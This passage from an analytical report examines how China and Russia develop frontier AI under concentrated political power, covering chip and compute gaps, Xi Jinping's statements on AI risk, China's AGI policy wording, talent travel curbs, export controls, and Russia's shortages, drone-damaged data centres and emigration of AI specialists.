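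Money is a more serious weakness. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together. But they have many users. Fortune reported that in mid-July 2026, the five most popular models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose between models, all came from Chinese companies. BOFIT (2026), a research institute at Finland's central bank, counts four Chinese models among the five best open-weight ones.

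Chinese models are cheap, and the developer of an open-weight model may earn nothing from people who run it themselves. A laboratory with many users but little revenue has less to spend on its next model, and export controls make each useful chip more expensive.

Investors can fill part of the gap. Z.ai and MiniMax listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Cunningham reports that Moonshot's latest round raised $3.5 billion and valued the company at $35 billion. By comparison, OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. DeepSeek did not seek money from institutional investors until July 2026, and it paused a planned follow-up round after the leak.

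### How far behind the models are

Chinese models are closer to the frontier than China's disadvantage in chips would suggest. Epoch AI combined the results of many tests into one index and found that the best Chinese model trailed the best American one by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025. The gap ranged from four to 14 months. The real lag is probably longer, because laboratories can train their models for public tests and American companies sometimes keep their best models private for months.

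The laboratories achieve this partly with designs that need less compute. Moonshot's Kimi K3, which some Western commentators regard as a frontier-class model, has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only 104 billion for each token. Moonshot has not said how much data it used, but Cunningham estimates that if it used about as much as Meituan did, pre-training took about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 5% of Grok 4's total. He calculates that 50,000 of Huawei's newest chips could do such a run in 49 days, though his range extends to 146 days. The whole project, including experiments and failed attempts, might need 50,000 to 100,000 chips for much of a year.

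American companies say distillation is another reason for the small gap. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of its models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The evidence comes mainly from the accusers' account records, which outsiders cannot check.

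DeepSeek has denied part of this. When it published a peer-reviewed paper on its R1 model in September 2025, it said R1 had not learned to reason by copying OpenAI's outputs, but acknowledged that the web pages used to train the underlying model might have contained text from other companies' models. That reply came before Anthropic's accusation and does not address it.

Even if Anthropic is right, it is hard to tell how much the copying helped. If the exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens each, they would add up to about 32 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of the text that Meituan used for pre-training. That is far too little to build a model from, but a small set of excellent examples can help a lot in the later stages of training, such as when a model learns to write software. Distillation probably shortens the lag by some months, but it doesn't explain how Chinese engineers designed and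 trained the large models they then improved this way.

### Will the compute gap widen or close?

Epoch AI expects China to remain far behind in compute until at least 2030. Based on specifications, Nvidia's best chip is about seven times as fast as Huawei's in 2026, and Epoch expects the gap to grow to about 17.5 times in 2027. By 2028, it expects Nvidia to produce nearly 100 million H100-equivalents a year. Huawei would produce about a million if it had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

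These figures suggest that Huawei's output will drop from almost 4% of Nvidia's to about 1%, largely because of the loss of foreign memory. If one counts only Huawei chips with Chinese HBM in both years, Nvidia's lead shrinks from about 200-fold to 100-fold. Smuggled memory would also raise Huawei's output, but Epoch calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply in 2028, which Epoch considers implausible, it would make only about 11% as much compute as Nvidia.

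The Council on Foreign Relations is even more pessimistic about Huawei. It argues that even if Huawei increased its production a hundredfold by 2027, it would still make less than half as much as Nvidia. This is hard to reconcile with Epoch's estimate of 880,000 for Huawei's total output in 2026, because a hundred times that is almost four times what Nvidia will make that year. The Council's claim fits much better if one counts only chips with Chinese HBM. Both organisations expect the shortage to last, and the Council thinks it will get worse because Chinese demand is growing so fast.

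Other forecasters give China a serious chance of overtaking the United States after 2030 in both compute and model quality. They think that by then China might have its own extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technology used to make the most advanced chips, and American companies might be short of electricity. This is consistent with Epoch's forecast, which hardly goes beyond 2030. Epoch also expects China to build its own extreme ultraviolet machines only after that date.

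The electricity argument seems the stronger of the two, since Chinese companies can already make up for inefficient chips by using more power. The lithography argument depends on a machine that China doesn't yet have. Even in Epoch's optimistic scenario for Chinese memory production, Huawei makes only 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, fewer than Nvidia will make in 2026. After mastering the machines, China would have to build factories around them and run those factories for several years before its total stock of chips could catch up. A Chinese lead therefore seems unlikely in the early 2030s, though it is quite possible later in the decade.

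## China: what Xi Jinping and the Party control

Xi Jinping has more power over China's AI companies than an American president has over American ones. Anthropic refused the American military's terms, sued the government and kept growing, which a Chinese laboratory could hardly do. Even so, company heads such as DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng seem to make most decisions about which models to build. Xi and the Communist Party have set broad aims for AI and forbidden particular actions, such as the sale of a start-up to Meta. Little public evidence suggests that they have ordered a laboratory to build a particular model.

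### What Xi has said about AI

Much of what outsiders know about Xi's views on AI comes from study sessions of the Politburo, the two dozen or so people at the top of the Party. The Politburo meets for half a day almost every month to study a subject Xi has chosen (Rinehart, 2025, *China's AI Strategy*). An expert briefs the members, Xi speaks, and state media publish a summary, which officials and company heads read for hints about what he wants.

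At the first session on AI, in October 2018, Xi called the technology "a key strategic lever" in global competition and urged scientists to explore its frontiers (Johnson, 2025, *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*). He wanted breakthroughs in basic theory and Chinese control over the key technologies.

The second session came in April 2025, a few months after DeepSeek became famous. Xi told the Politburo to concentrate on mastering advanced chips and basic software, presumably because of American export controls. He also spoke of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and wanted systems to monitor AI, give early warning and respond to emergencies. DigiChina's *Xi’s Message to the Politburo on AI* collects comments by specialists. In it, Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou point out that China's leaders had never before called the risks of AI unprecedented. Helen Toner of Georgetown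 University noticed that the summary did not mention large language models, AGI or superintelligence.

Xi's warnings became stronger in 2026. In January, at a Politburo session on future technologies in general, he raised the danger of losing control. On 8 July he told the country's scientists that AI was an "increasingly apparent double-edged sword". Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) describes this as a shift from saying AI might go wrong to saying it is going wrong.

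Nine days later Xi gave the main speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, his first time attending in person (Vaid, 2026, *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation*). He asked how people could get along with thinking machines, and how to ensure security when algorithms take part in decisions. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies writes in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* that this was his first known warning specifically about losing control of AI.

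It is less clear what he meant by control. Western safety researchers mostly worry about a highly capable system that pursues aims its makers did not intend. In Chinese policy, Arcesati explains, "control" can also mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group gives another reason for the change of tone. While Chinese models lagged, officials could treat the safety of the models themselves as a distant problem, but they can't credibly do so now that the models are close to the frontier and Beijing wants a leading role in setting global rules.

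Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China expects the speech to bring more testing before release and stricter rules on what companies may publish. Xi also repeated his support for open-source AI, so he does not seem to want the laboratories to slow down much. He did not name AGI as a goal in either of the two Politburo summaries on AI.

### The AGI passage in the Five-Year Plan

China's 15th Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026, mentions artificial general intelligence in a sentence that also encourages work on several kinds of AI, including agents and robots. The plan calls for China to "explore pathways toward the development of Artificial General Intelligence", in the translation used in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* (Qian, 2026).

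The Chinese term, 通用人工智能, could refer to AGI or just to AI that can do many different tasks, because its first two characters can mean "general" or "general-purpose". ChatGPT and its Chinese rivals already fit the weaker meaning. The term also appeared in a 2017 national AI plan, and Qian accepts that "general-purpose AI" was a safe translation then. She thinks it no longer is, because the new plan covers "general-purpose large models" in a separate sentence. If the drafters had meant only such models, they would have been telling the country to look for a path to something it already had.

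This is a good argument for the stronger translation, but it does not show how the drafters would define AGI. They could have meant a broad field in which large models are one approach among several. Local governments have used the term loosely. In 2023 the city of Beijing announced measures for "exploring new paths toward AGI", in Johnson's translation, that also covered shared computing, public datasets and the use of general AI in medicine and finance. But the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), which the city and national ministries support, has worked since 2020 towards agents with the core mental abilities of a human being, so some state-funded scientists were using the term in its stronger sense well before 2026.

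The passage is half a sentence in a plan of about 140 pages, and Qian notes that the executive summary does not mention AGI. The passage can still matter, because ministries and provinces look to the plan when they decide what to fund. But "explore" does not commit them to a date, a budget or a level of capability.

### Is Beijing racing to build AGI?

Johnson, a fellow of the Jamestown Foundation in Washington, believes AGI has been central to Beijing's strategy for years. He points to BIGAI, local AGI programmes in Beijing, Anhui and Shanghai, and the government's "AI+" plan of August 2025, which set goals for 2027, 2030 and 2035. In his view, the leadership expects adoption and frontier research to reinforce each other. Adoption brings economic growth and makes the Party more popular, and research could give China an AGI that it controls.

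Much of this evidence depends on translating the disputed term as AGI every time. Anhui's programme looks more like ordinary industrial policy, since it included a competition for business applications, with subsidies for winners who moved to the province. The AI+ plan is mainly about spreading AI through science, industry and government, and Johnson has to infer a goal of "applied AGI" from this. If spreading AI counts as pursuing AGI, almost any Chinese AI policy would support his case.

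Rinehart reads the same policies as a plan to put adoption first. State television's headline on the April 2025 session stressed an "application-oriented approach", and most delegates who discussed AGI at China's annual parliamentary meetings in 2024 saw it as a distant goal. Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, writes in DigiChina that after ChatGPT appeared, the government tried to improve access to computing and data across the country instead of putting key resources behind handpicked AGI champions. This is the best evidence for Rinehart's reading because it concerns what the state did with its resources. The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* also calls the story of a race to AGI misleading.

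However, Rinehart and Loke wrote in the spring of 2025, before the Five-Year Plan. And a government can want both widespread AI and the best models. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society read the April session as a response to American attempts to hold China back and concluded that the race for AI supremacy was under way. In the same collection, Johanna Costigan suggested that officials tacitly favoured AGI, provided it was useful to the economy and reasonably safe.

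Qian thinks the push for AGI comes from scientists and companies, and the leadership is gradually adopting their ideas. She calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled". Many Chinese researchers expect AGI to come from AI that learns by acting in the physical world through robots, an approach that suits a country with many factories and few advanced chips. The American laboratories mostly hope that AI will speed up its own development by writing code and doing research. Qian finds several of the Chinese scientists' ideas in the Five-Year Plan, such as using groups of cooperating agents and combining general and specialised models.

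The similar wording could also have come from researchers adopting the government's language, since Qian herself describes state-backed laboratories that justify their research in the government's terms. The evidence from Zheng Nanning, the expert who briefed the Politburo in April 2025, is even more ambiguous. Qian cites him as a scientist with a theory of AGI who reached the leadership directly. Toner cites the choice of Zheng, a specialist in computer vision, as a sign that the Politburo was not very interested in the latest developments. Both could be right if the leaders wanted a respected elder scientist and happened to hear his views on AGI.

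How China allocates its scarce chips could help test the three readings, because a chip can't train a frontier model and serve hospitals or factories at the same time. If Johnson is right, the government would give a few laboratories priority for the best chips, even when ordinary companies go without, and set targets for what the models can do. If adoption comes first, officials would let the laboratories run short rather than the companies. Qian's account would gain support if the government kept basing policy on ideas that companies had already paid to develop.

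A combination of Rinehart's and Qian's readings seems to fit the evidence best so far. The leading laboratories have grown mainly on private money, while much of the known state effort has gone into shared infrastructure, local schemes and research institutes. But Beijing's priorities are a poor guide to how hard the laboratories are pushing towards advanced AI. MiniMax, which its Chinese peers regard as purely commercial, claimed in February 2026 that AI was writing 80% of its new code. The Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, reported in 2025 that its system had found more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. According to Qian, neither described this as a route to self-improving AI. A government that watches only for Xi to announce a race to AGI could therefore miss much of the work.

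There is no public evidence of a single state-run project to build AGI. BIGAI, one of several research institutes with state support, comes closest in name and purpose. Qian rejects the idea of a secret Manhattan Project. A project on the scale of a frontier training run would also be hard to hide. 100,000 H100-equivalents would need about 210 megawatts at the efficiency of Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia, and the cooling equipment for a site that large is visible in satellite images. Analysts might not know who was using the site, though, and a smaller secret project could escape notice.

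### Keeping researchers in China

Since early 2026, leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek have needed government approval to travel abroad. Officials have begun telling some founders and executives that their spouses and children need approval too, even for short trips, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). The article relies on unnamed sources, and it is unclear how many families the new requirement covers. Beijing has long restricted travel by nuclear scientists, prominent university researchers and heads of state-owned companies, but its restrictions on people in the private AI industry are new.

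Approval rules can keep an engineer in the country, but they can't make him come up with good ideas or work on a particular model. They may also drive away younger people. The Business Times suggests that engineers with global ambitions may have to choose between staying at home and leaving earlier in their careers, before they are important enough to be restricted. A Chinese researcher in California would also have a reason not to return, since he might not be able to leave again.

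The damage from travel limits on engineers will probably take years to show, because DeepSeek, at least, has recruited mostly in China. The scientists on Mao's bomb project succeeded in a far more closed country, but they kept control over their work. Engineers who accept travel limits for the sake of the country may feel differently once officials also decide whether their children can go on holiday abroad.

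A separate set of exit rules, translated in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), took effect on 15 September 2026. Under Article 4, the commerce ministry and other central departments can bar citizens from leaving China for breaking technology export rules in a way that "may endanger" industrial or technological security. Article 6 requires officials to give the person written reasons, unless doing so might affect matters such as national security or a criminal investigation.

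Song and Guan (2026), who analysed the rules for the law firm Han Kun, stress that Article 4 applies only if there has been a violation. Officials may not use it against someone just because of their job or employer, and the rules do not create a general system of exit approval. The travel approvals for AI staff therefore seem to have another basis, which the government has not explained publicly. The technology exit ban has no fixed maximum length, unlike the other exit bans in Article 4.

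Chinese officials told reporters that they wanted to stop people from going abroad and illegally transferring technology, according to UDN's *中國出入境新規9月15日實施 涉管制技術者難出國門*, a Taiwanese report. Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore warns more broadly in The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) that officials can define security offences vaguely and change the definitions easily. The consultancy Timewell (2026) had found no reported use of the technology provision by 6 November, so the provision may so far have mainly affected people who are unsure what they are allowed to discuss with colleagues abroad.

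### Selling companies and exporting models

Beijing has used its power over AI companies most openly in the case of Manus, an AI agent start-up that had moved from China to Singapore. In December 2025, Meta agreed to buy it for $2 billion. China's commerce ministry examined the deal, and the National Development and Reform Commission, the main economic planning agency, then led a security review. The government ordered Meta to undo the purchase and later moved to limit American investment in sensitive technology companies.

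The order stopped a sale and showed founders that moving to Singapore would not put a company beyond Beijing's reach, but it did not give the Party a better AI agent. Some founders will now probably keep their companies Chinese and look for Chinese investors, as Beijing would like. Others who hope to sell to an American company have a reason to leave before they build anything Beijing would want to review, and China would then lose both the founders and their companies.

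New regulations on overseas investment, which took effect on 1 July 2026 according to Asia Times (2026), have since given the state firmer legal grounds for such orders. The Jerusalem Post reports that the regulations let the State Council, China's cabinet, review overseas investments and asset transfers, and order investors to sell their shares.

On 16 October the ministries of commerce and of science and technology proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft would ban the export of six and require a licence for the other 17, according to JT&N's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by a Beijing law firm. The banned technologies would include high-performance agents for use in defence or critical infrastructure and models trained on what the government calls "core data". Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) reports that the licensed group would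 include methods for running clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips. These methods are close to the tacit knowledge that a new laboratory abroad would need most.

For large models, a company would need a licence to export the weights, source code or other core technology if the model met any of these conditions:

- its training used at least 10²⁶ FLOP;
- it has at least two trillion parameters;
- it ranks among the world's top ten in certain respects, including performance, safety and how much people use it.

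No released Chinese model had reached the first threshold by 20 October, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). The largest Chinese training runs had used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a fifth of the threshold, while Grok 4 had used five times the threshold. Four recent Chinese models exceeded two trillion parameters, including Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max. The ranking test is the vaguest because the draft does not specify whose rankings count. It could cover a popular but fairly weak model.

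The draft has large exceptions. It would exempt technology that is already public, as well as access to a model through a website, an app or a programming interface. New open-source releases could get automatic licences, which would let a company go ahead once it had registered the export, according to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. The ban and licence requirements were still a draft in mid-November, but companies had to register exports from 16 October. On 22 October an account linked to state television announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). DeepSeek had not released a model above two trillion parameters at the time, so it may have registered because it expected the ranking test to apply, or out of caution.

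China's commerce ministry says it wants to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. ChinaTalk points out that the same list has recently given China leverage over technologies whose production it dominates, such as rare earth processing. The United States has also tried to limit access to AI models. In June 2026 its Commerce Department asked Anthropic to keep foreign nationals off some of its most powerful models, though the restriction was temporary, according to KSAT's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (2026).

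Licences give Beijing some ability to steer the laboratories. Officials could approve one release quickly and hold up another, and a laboratory might choose a model's size or training data with the rules in mind. According to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), Alibaba has said it plans models with five to ten trillion parameters. All of these would be well above the limit. People who download a model run it on their own chips. If officials made open releases difficult, laboratories would have to serve more foreign users from the laboratories' own computers, which would use up scarce chips.

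China could also lose researchers because of the controls, since the exit rules cover people who break the rules on exporting technology. A longer list of controlled technologies gives engineers more ways to break those rules, perhaps by sharing code with a colleague at an overseas office. Some of the best engineers may prefer an employer abroad where they don't have to worry about this. But the exemption for published papers lets Chinese researchers keep much of the openness that helps laboratories attract people.

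### Who gets the chips

Control over chips would let Xi start AI projects as well as stop them. If he gave one laboratory most of China's best chips and the electricity to run them, its engineers could try a project too large for any Chinese company alone. The state has some of the means to do this. It builds computing centres, and Beijing's 2023 measures called for pooling computing power from several clouds. The state can also affect demand for chips, as it did when it restricted imports of Nvidia's H20.

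There is little public evidence that officials choose which laboratory gets the chips. According to the leaked transcript of Liang Wenfeng's remarks, DeepSeek had been allocated its Huawei chips. The government may have decided this, or Huawei may just have been dividing its limited output among customers. If the government did allocate the chips, it gave DeepSeek far too few for a frontier training run.

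The American restrictions of November 2026 may make the government more involved, because laboratories that lose access to rented chips abroad will compete for the same domestic supply. Officials could then help either the most capable teams or the best connected ones, and a laboratory that depended on them for chips would find it harder to ignore their wishes. Researchers at a laboratory that lost out could move to a favoured one, but they might instead leave China or stop training large models.

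Xi's officials would need honest reports of how bad the chip shortage is to allocate chips well. After the new restrictions, the venture capitalist Bob Chen wrote a post called "China's AI Models Face Their Darkest Hour". The Korea Times reported that it spread widely in the industry before it was taken down, but did not say who removed it. If a censor removed it, engineers may keep such bad news to themselves, as Obeidi did in Iraq.

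## Russia under Putin

Vladimir Putin has far fewer chips to allocate than Xi Jinping. Russia makes no advanced AI chips and can import few. In October 2026, Ukrainian drones damaged some of its best computing equipment. Putin still wants Russia to build its own large models, and he repeated this on 26 November 2026 at AI Journey, an annual Moscow conference run by Sber, the state-controlled bank that leads Russia's AI development.

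### What Putin wants

Putin told the conference that Russia was betting on "sovereign foundation models", meaning large general-purpose models that Russians build and control. *IN BRIEF*, a list of his statements from the state news agency TASS, includes two reasons. He did not want foreigners to be able to shut everything down by pressing a "button", and he warned that a model trained on foreign values would quietly pass them on to millions of people. He proposed extending the national AI strategy to 2036. He also told officials to develop nuclear power plants for AI, according to Sputnik's *Russia Will Strive to Ensure That AI Adoption More Widespread* (2026).

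Putin also played down his 2017 remark that whoever leads in AI will rule the world, saying that even the latest AI no longer guarantees technological superiority. This view suits him because Russia has fallen behind, but it may be sincere, since he talked a good deal about using AI to make up for Russia's shortage of workers.

The most quoted part of the speech was about shortages. Reuters' Gleb Bryanski, in *Kazakhstan boosts AI cooperation with Russia*, quotes Putin as saying that electricity, power grids and a "complex component base" were becoming bottlenecks "in the technological race". The Russian text from the state agency Prime shows that he was talking about the race in general, rather than about Russia in particular, and had just mentioned the giant computing centres under construction. He added that banks lending to such projects might not get their money back, which a leader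 planning a crash programme is unlikely to have said. Still, all the shortages he listed are worse in Russia than in the United States or China.

Putin has often responded to Russia's weakness in AI by calling for new bodies and plans. In a November 2025 speech, he called for a national task force on Russian generative models, as Bryanski (2025) reported in *Russia's Putin calls for national AI task force*. He also proposed a national action plan in that speech. In April 2026 he announced a committee to develop and coordinate AI strategy. According to www1.ru's *The Kremlin Discusses a Complete Transition to Sovereign AI* (2026), he also demanded that Russians carry out the whole cycle of developing and training foundation models without foreign software libraries.

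The government has already had to allow for foreign models in its definition of Russian AI. The Atlantic Council's *Russia wants to sell ‘sovereign AI’ abroad. Here’s what it’s really selling* describes a law that Putin signed on 26 July 2026. The law applies to models with at least a billion parameters, about a thousandth of the largest published counts. A Russian developer must control a "sovereign" model throughout its life and be able to reproduce it fully. A "national" model may contain openly licensed foreign components. Both kinds must run in Russian-owned data centres in Russia and pass a check for "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values".

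The oil company Rosneft, which is close to the Kremlin, called the stricter standard, under which Russian firms would have to do all the development and training, technically unfeasible, according to the Czech broadcaster ČT24. Rosneft said Russia lacked the computing infrastructure and enough relevant data in Russian.

### Chips and electricity

The United States, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan restricted chip exports to Russia after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. In 2024, Russia's imports of GPUs and other chips essential for AI were 84% below their pre-war level, according to a Wall Street Journal article, republished by To Vima, that used United Nations trade data. China and Hong Kong supplied 92% of those imports, up from about 22% in 2021.

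However, China did not replace the lost supply. Between 2021, the pre-war baseline, and 2024, the value of Russia's imports of these chips fell by 84%. Imports from China and Hong Kong fell by about a third, while imports from everywhere else fell by 98%. China and Hong Kong supplied 22% of the total in 2021 and nearly all of it in 2024. The real fall in imports was probably smaller, because the data leave out some shipments through third countries. But smuggling may not solve the problem. Yury Podorozhnyy, a former Russian technology executive now in London, told the Journal that the main difficulty was buying chips at scale.

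Russia cannot make up the difference with domestic chips. It had two families of its own processors, Elbrus and Baikal, but TSMC manufactured both in Taiwan and stopped after the invasion. The Russia Program's *Russia Is Drifting from U.S. to Chinese Technological Dependency* reports that more than 300,000 finished or partly finished Baikal chips were stranded there, and that Chinese factories refused the work for fear of American sanctions. The stranded chips were ordinary processors, not AI chips. Russian chipmakers hope to produce 28-nanometre chips by 2030, while American companies are already moving to two nanometres.

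In May 2026 Sber's chief executive, German Gref, went to China to discuss access to the country's best chips. A person with knowledge of the talks told Reuters that they were inconclusive. Chinese laboratories don't have enough good chips themselves, so Beijing has a practical reason to refuse as well as a diplomatic one.

Russia has about 1.8 gigawatts of data-centre capacity, compared with 50.4 in the United States and 30.9 in China, according to The Moscow Times, as cited in SITA's *Rusko zaostáva v umelej inteligencii, Putin varuje pred prenikaním cudzích hodnôt*. The Russia Program gives an estimate of 2.6 gigawatts for April 2024. The two estimates for Russia probably measure different things, but the United States has at least 19 times as much capacity on either one.

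All these totals include ordinary data centres, so they do not measure AI capacity, but they suggest electricity is not the main obstacle to a single frontier run. A run on 100,000 H100s needs about 130 megawatts, or 7% of 1.8 gigawatts. If Putin had the chips, he could order other users off the power supply, though this would do some harm to the banks and shops that depend on it.

Electricity is a bigger obstacle to expansion. Moscow and St Petersburg have about 80% of Russia's data centres, and their grids are close to their limits, according to Kurir's *PUTINOV VELIKI PLAN DOŽIVEO TEŽAK UDARAC!*, which summarises another Moscow Times report. The Moscow region was to gain only 66 megawatts of new capacity in 2026 instead of a planned 199. Aleksandr Krainov, who heads AI development at Yandex, Russia's largest technology company, said that companies could not get permission to use as much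 power as they needed. Russia has plenty of energy in total, so the problem is largely the grids and the location of the data centres.

### Russia's largest known AI cluster

Yandex's Chervonenkis is the most powerful Russian AI machine in the public rankings. It once ranked 19th among the world's supercomputers. By the specifications Yandex gave in 2021, it has about 1,600 of Nvidia's A100 chips, which are worth roughly 530 H100s. A training run the size of Grok 4's takes about 14.5 million chip-days, so on Chervonenkis it would take

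$$\frac{14.5\times10^{6}\ \text{chip-days}}{530\ \text{chips}} \approx 27{,}000\ \text{days} \approx 75\ \text{years}$$

Russian companies keep information about their data centres confidential, so a cluster larger than Chervonenkis may exist. But one ten times its size would still need more than seven years. Chervonenkis is also below the threshold of about 750 H100s at which the new American rule on rented computing applies.

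The machine could train smaller models. It would take about four years to repeat the GPT-4 training run and about 18 months to complete one the size of Meituan's LongCat. The Russia Program's claim that Russian companies can adapt existing models but cannot train large language models from scratch is therefore a little too strong. The companies can train modest ones if they use their best cluster for little else.

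### The drone strikes of October 2026

Even that became doubtful in October. The New Indian Express' *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services* reports that drones hit the Yandex data centre in Sasovo on 8 October. The site houses two of the company's three supercomputers, including Chervonenkis. Drones hit Yandex sites in Kaluga and Vladimir over the next three days, a Sber data centre in Balakovo on 14 October, and a data centre serving the social network VKontakte on 18 October. The damaged Yandex and Sber sites had about 11% of Russia's data-centre capacity, or roughly 200 megawatts.

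The independent Russian outlet T-invariant found that all three Yandex supercomputers had shut down indefinitely, according to UA.News' *Ukrainian strikes have set back the development of AI in Russia* (2026). Yandex had cooled its servers directly with outside air to save energy, so when the buildings burned, soot entered the racks and caused short circuits. Cleaning the servers could take six months, and replacing ruined A100 chips under sanctions could take years.

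Outsiders do not know how many chips survived. Yandex has disclosed little, and UA.News is based in Ukraine, which benefits if people believe the damage was severe. Yandex restored most of its main cloud services within days using other data centres, but those services can run on ordinary servers, which are much easier to replace than a supercomputer.

Russia's requirement that companies keep data inside the country made the damage worse, because it left Yandex few places to put backups beyond the reach of drones. Putin has since signed a decree that lets Russian companies use data centres abroad if the security services agree. He also approved a programme to build data centres in the coal regions of Kuzbass and Yakutia, where old mines could shelter them, according to a New York Times report summarised by the Ukrainian outlet Glavcom.

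Kazakhstan is an obvious place for Russia to look for foreign computing power. Its president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, attended AI Journey and told Putin that Sber and Yandex were welcome in Kazakhstan. A Kazakh company, Freedom Holding, is ordering up to 300 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips. At the usual eight chips per server, that would be up to 2,400 chips, each several times as fast as an A100. But the American rule of November 2026 would require a licence to supply chips to a Kazakh data centre that did large-scale computing for Sber, and Washington seems unlikely to grant one during the war.

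### The models and their Chinese foundations

Russia's two best-known AI products are Sber's GigaChat and Yandex's assistant Alice. They compete in Russia but have few users abroad. A state-affiliated centre at the Higher School of Economics in Moscow estimated that the country was three to five years behind the United States and China in generative AI, according to Jamestown's *Kremlin Adapting Western Chips for Military AI*.

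T-Bank, a private bank, is the clearest case of a Russian developer building on a Chinese model. It built T-Pro 2.0 on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen 3 and trained it further on Russian data. T-Bank said that starting from an existing model can save up to 90% of the cost of training from scratch. The evidence is weaker for the two leading developers, Yandex and Sber. The Russia Program says that some of their products are "reportedly" based on Chinese models, and ČT24 refers to public discussions and leaks. Neither source shows which versions of Sber's GigaChat or Yandex's Alice contain Chinese weights and which only borrow a design or were trained on another model's outputs.

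Chinese open-weight models partly protect Putin against a foreign shutdown, because nobody in Beijing can switch off a model that already runs on a Russian server. But a Chinese company can stop publishing new models, and China's draft export controls would let officials hold back the largest. Either step would leave Russian developers with an ageing model. Chinese models also come with Chinese political rules, so they do not automatically meet Putin's demand for Russian values.

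At AI Journey, Gref presented a new version of GigaChat and said it was approaching the leading Chinese models, including DeepSeek's. No independent test seems to have confirmed this. The closest evidence predates his claim. In late 2025, the best Russian model ranked 25th on the Russian-language version of LM Arena, a site where users rate models, behind older versions of ChatGPT and Gemini.

Gref's claim could be true, because a year is a long time in AI and open-weight models keep improving. If Sber did make a large jump, it could have used more computing power than outsiders know about, but a simpler explanation would be that it used a foreign base model or distillation.

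Russian developers also have to make their models politically safe. One of GigaChat's developers told The New York Times that the security services check whether the chatbot's answers respect traditional values. GigaChat refuses to give specific examples of opponents' criticism of Putin. Engineers who do this work can't spend that time improving the model's reasoning or programming.

### The people who left

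About 100,000 IT specialists, roughly a tenth of Russia's technology workforce, left the country in 2022, according to Maksut Shadayev, the minister for digital development (RFE/RL, 2025). Many left when the invasion of Ukraine began in February, and more followed after Putin ordered a military mobilisation in September.

Most of the 100,000 were not AI researchers, so the number is a poor guide to how many people who can train a large model have left. Anna Fedosova, who worked in Russian technology and now runs a start-up in Prague, estimates that 70–80% of the most talented AI workers have left. This is one emigrant's guess, but losing even a much smaller share could be serious because so few people have the necessary experience. An AI expert told RFE/RL about a developer's joke that almost all of Russia's best image-generation specialists had ended up in the same rented apartment in Yerevan.

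Russia still trains good programmers. Its students regularly win an international university programming contest. Samuel Bendett of CNA, an American research organisation, told World Finance (*Russia’s other AI war*) that the country has a strong pool of mathematicians and engineers. Moscow State University has announced an AI faculty, supported by the oligarch Oleg Deripaska, with a first class of 72 students. Those students would need several years and a large computing cluster to learn on before they could replace experienced people.

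Money is also scarce. Russian AI companies raised about $30 million in venture funding in 2024, while OpenAI alone raised more than $6 billion. Stepan Gershuni, a Russian technology investor, told The New York Times that a serious competitor would need several billion dollars, or even tens of billions. UNIAN quotes him as saying that Russian businesses do not have that money and that the government seems to be spending its own on other things.

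### Gref, the FSB and Tikhonova

Putin probably depends on Gref more than anyone else for a Russian AI model. Gref runs Sber, the bank that pays for GigaChat, and negotiates for chips in China. He also regularly discusses AI with Tokayev, according to sources cited by the newspaper Kommersant. He has been frank about Russia's weakness, saying in 2025 that the vast majority of Russian industries were "millions of light years away from AI". In September 2026 he complained that Sber could not compete on equal terms with Chinese companies that have almost no limits on capacity.

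Putin can hear from Gref and from a state-affiliated research centre that Russia is behind, whereas in Iraq Mahdi Obeidi was afraid to admit how long his centrifuge would take. But Gref can blame sanctions and the power grid for the shortages he describes. It would be riskier for him to tell Putin that Sber had wasted its chips on a failed training run.

The Federal Security Service (FSB), the main successor to the KGB, can restrict AI development, but it has no known team that could build a frontier model. Charter97's *Bloomberg раскрыл слабое место России в гонке ИИ* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the security agencies, above all the FSB, increasingly determine AI policy and have put control ahead of economic development. The security services decide whether a company may use foreign data centres. According to Global Voices' *AI warfare triggers Putin* (2026), an FSB department reportedly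 ordered mobile operators to restrict internet access in parts of Moscow in 2026. Bendett thinks such restrictions delay projects by cutting developers off from Western applications, databases and algorithms.

Katerina Tikhonova, whom the United States has sanctioned as Putin's daughter, has headed an AI institute at Moscow State University since 2020. The institute developed neither GigaChat nor Alice. Her appointment looks like the patronage that Hymans associates with neo-patrimonial states, but the institute has few chips, so it cannot have diverted much from the companies that developed those systems.

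### Does concentrated power cause stagnation?

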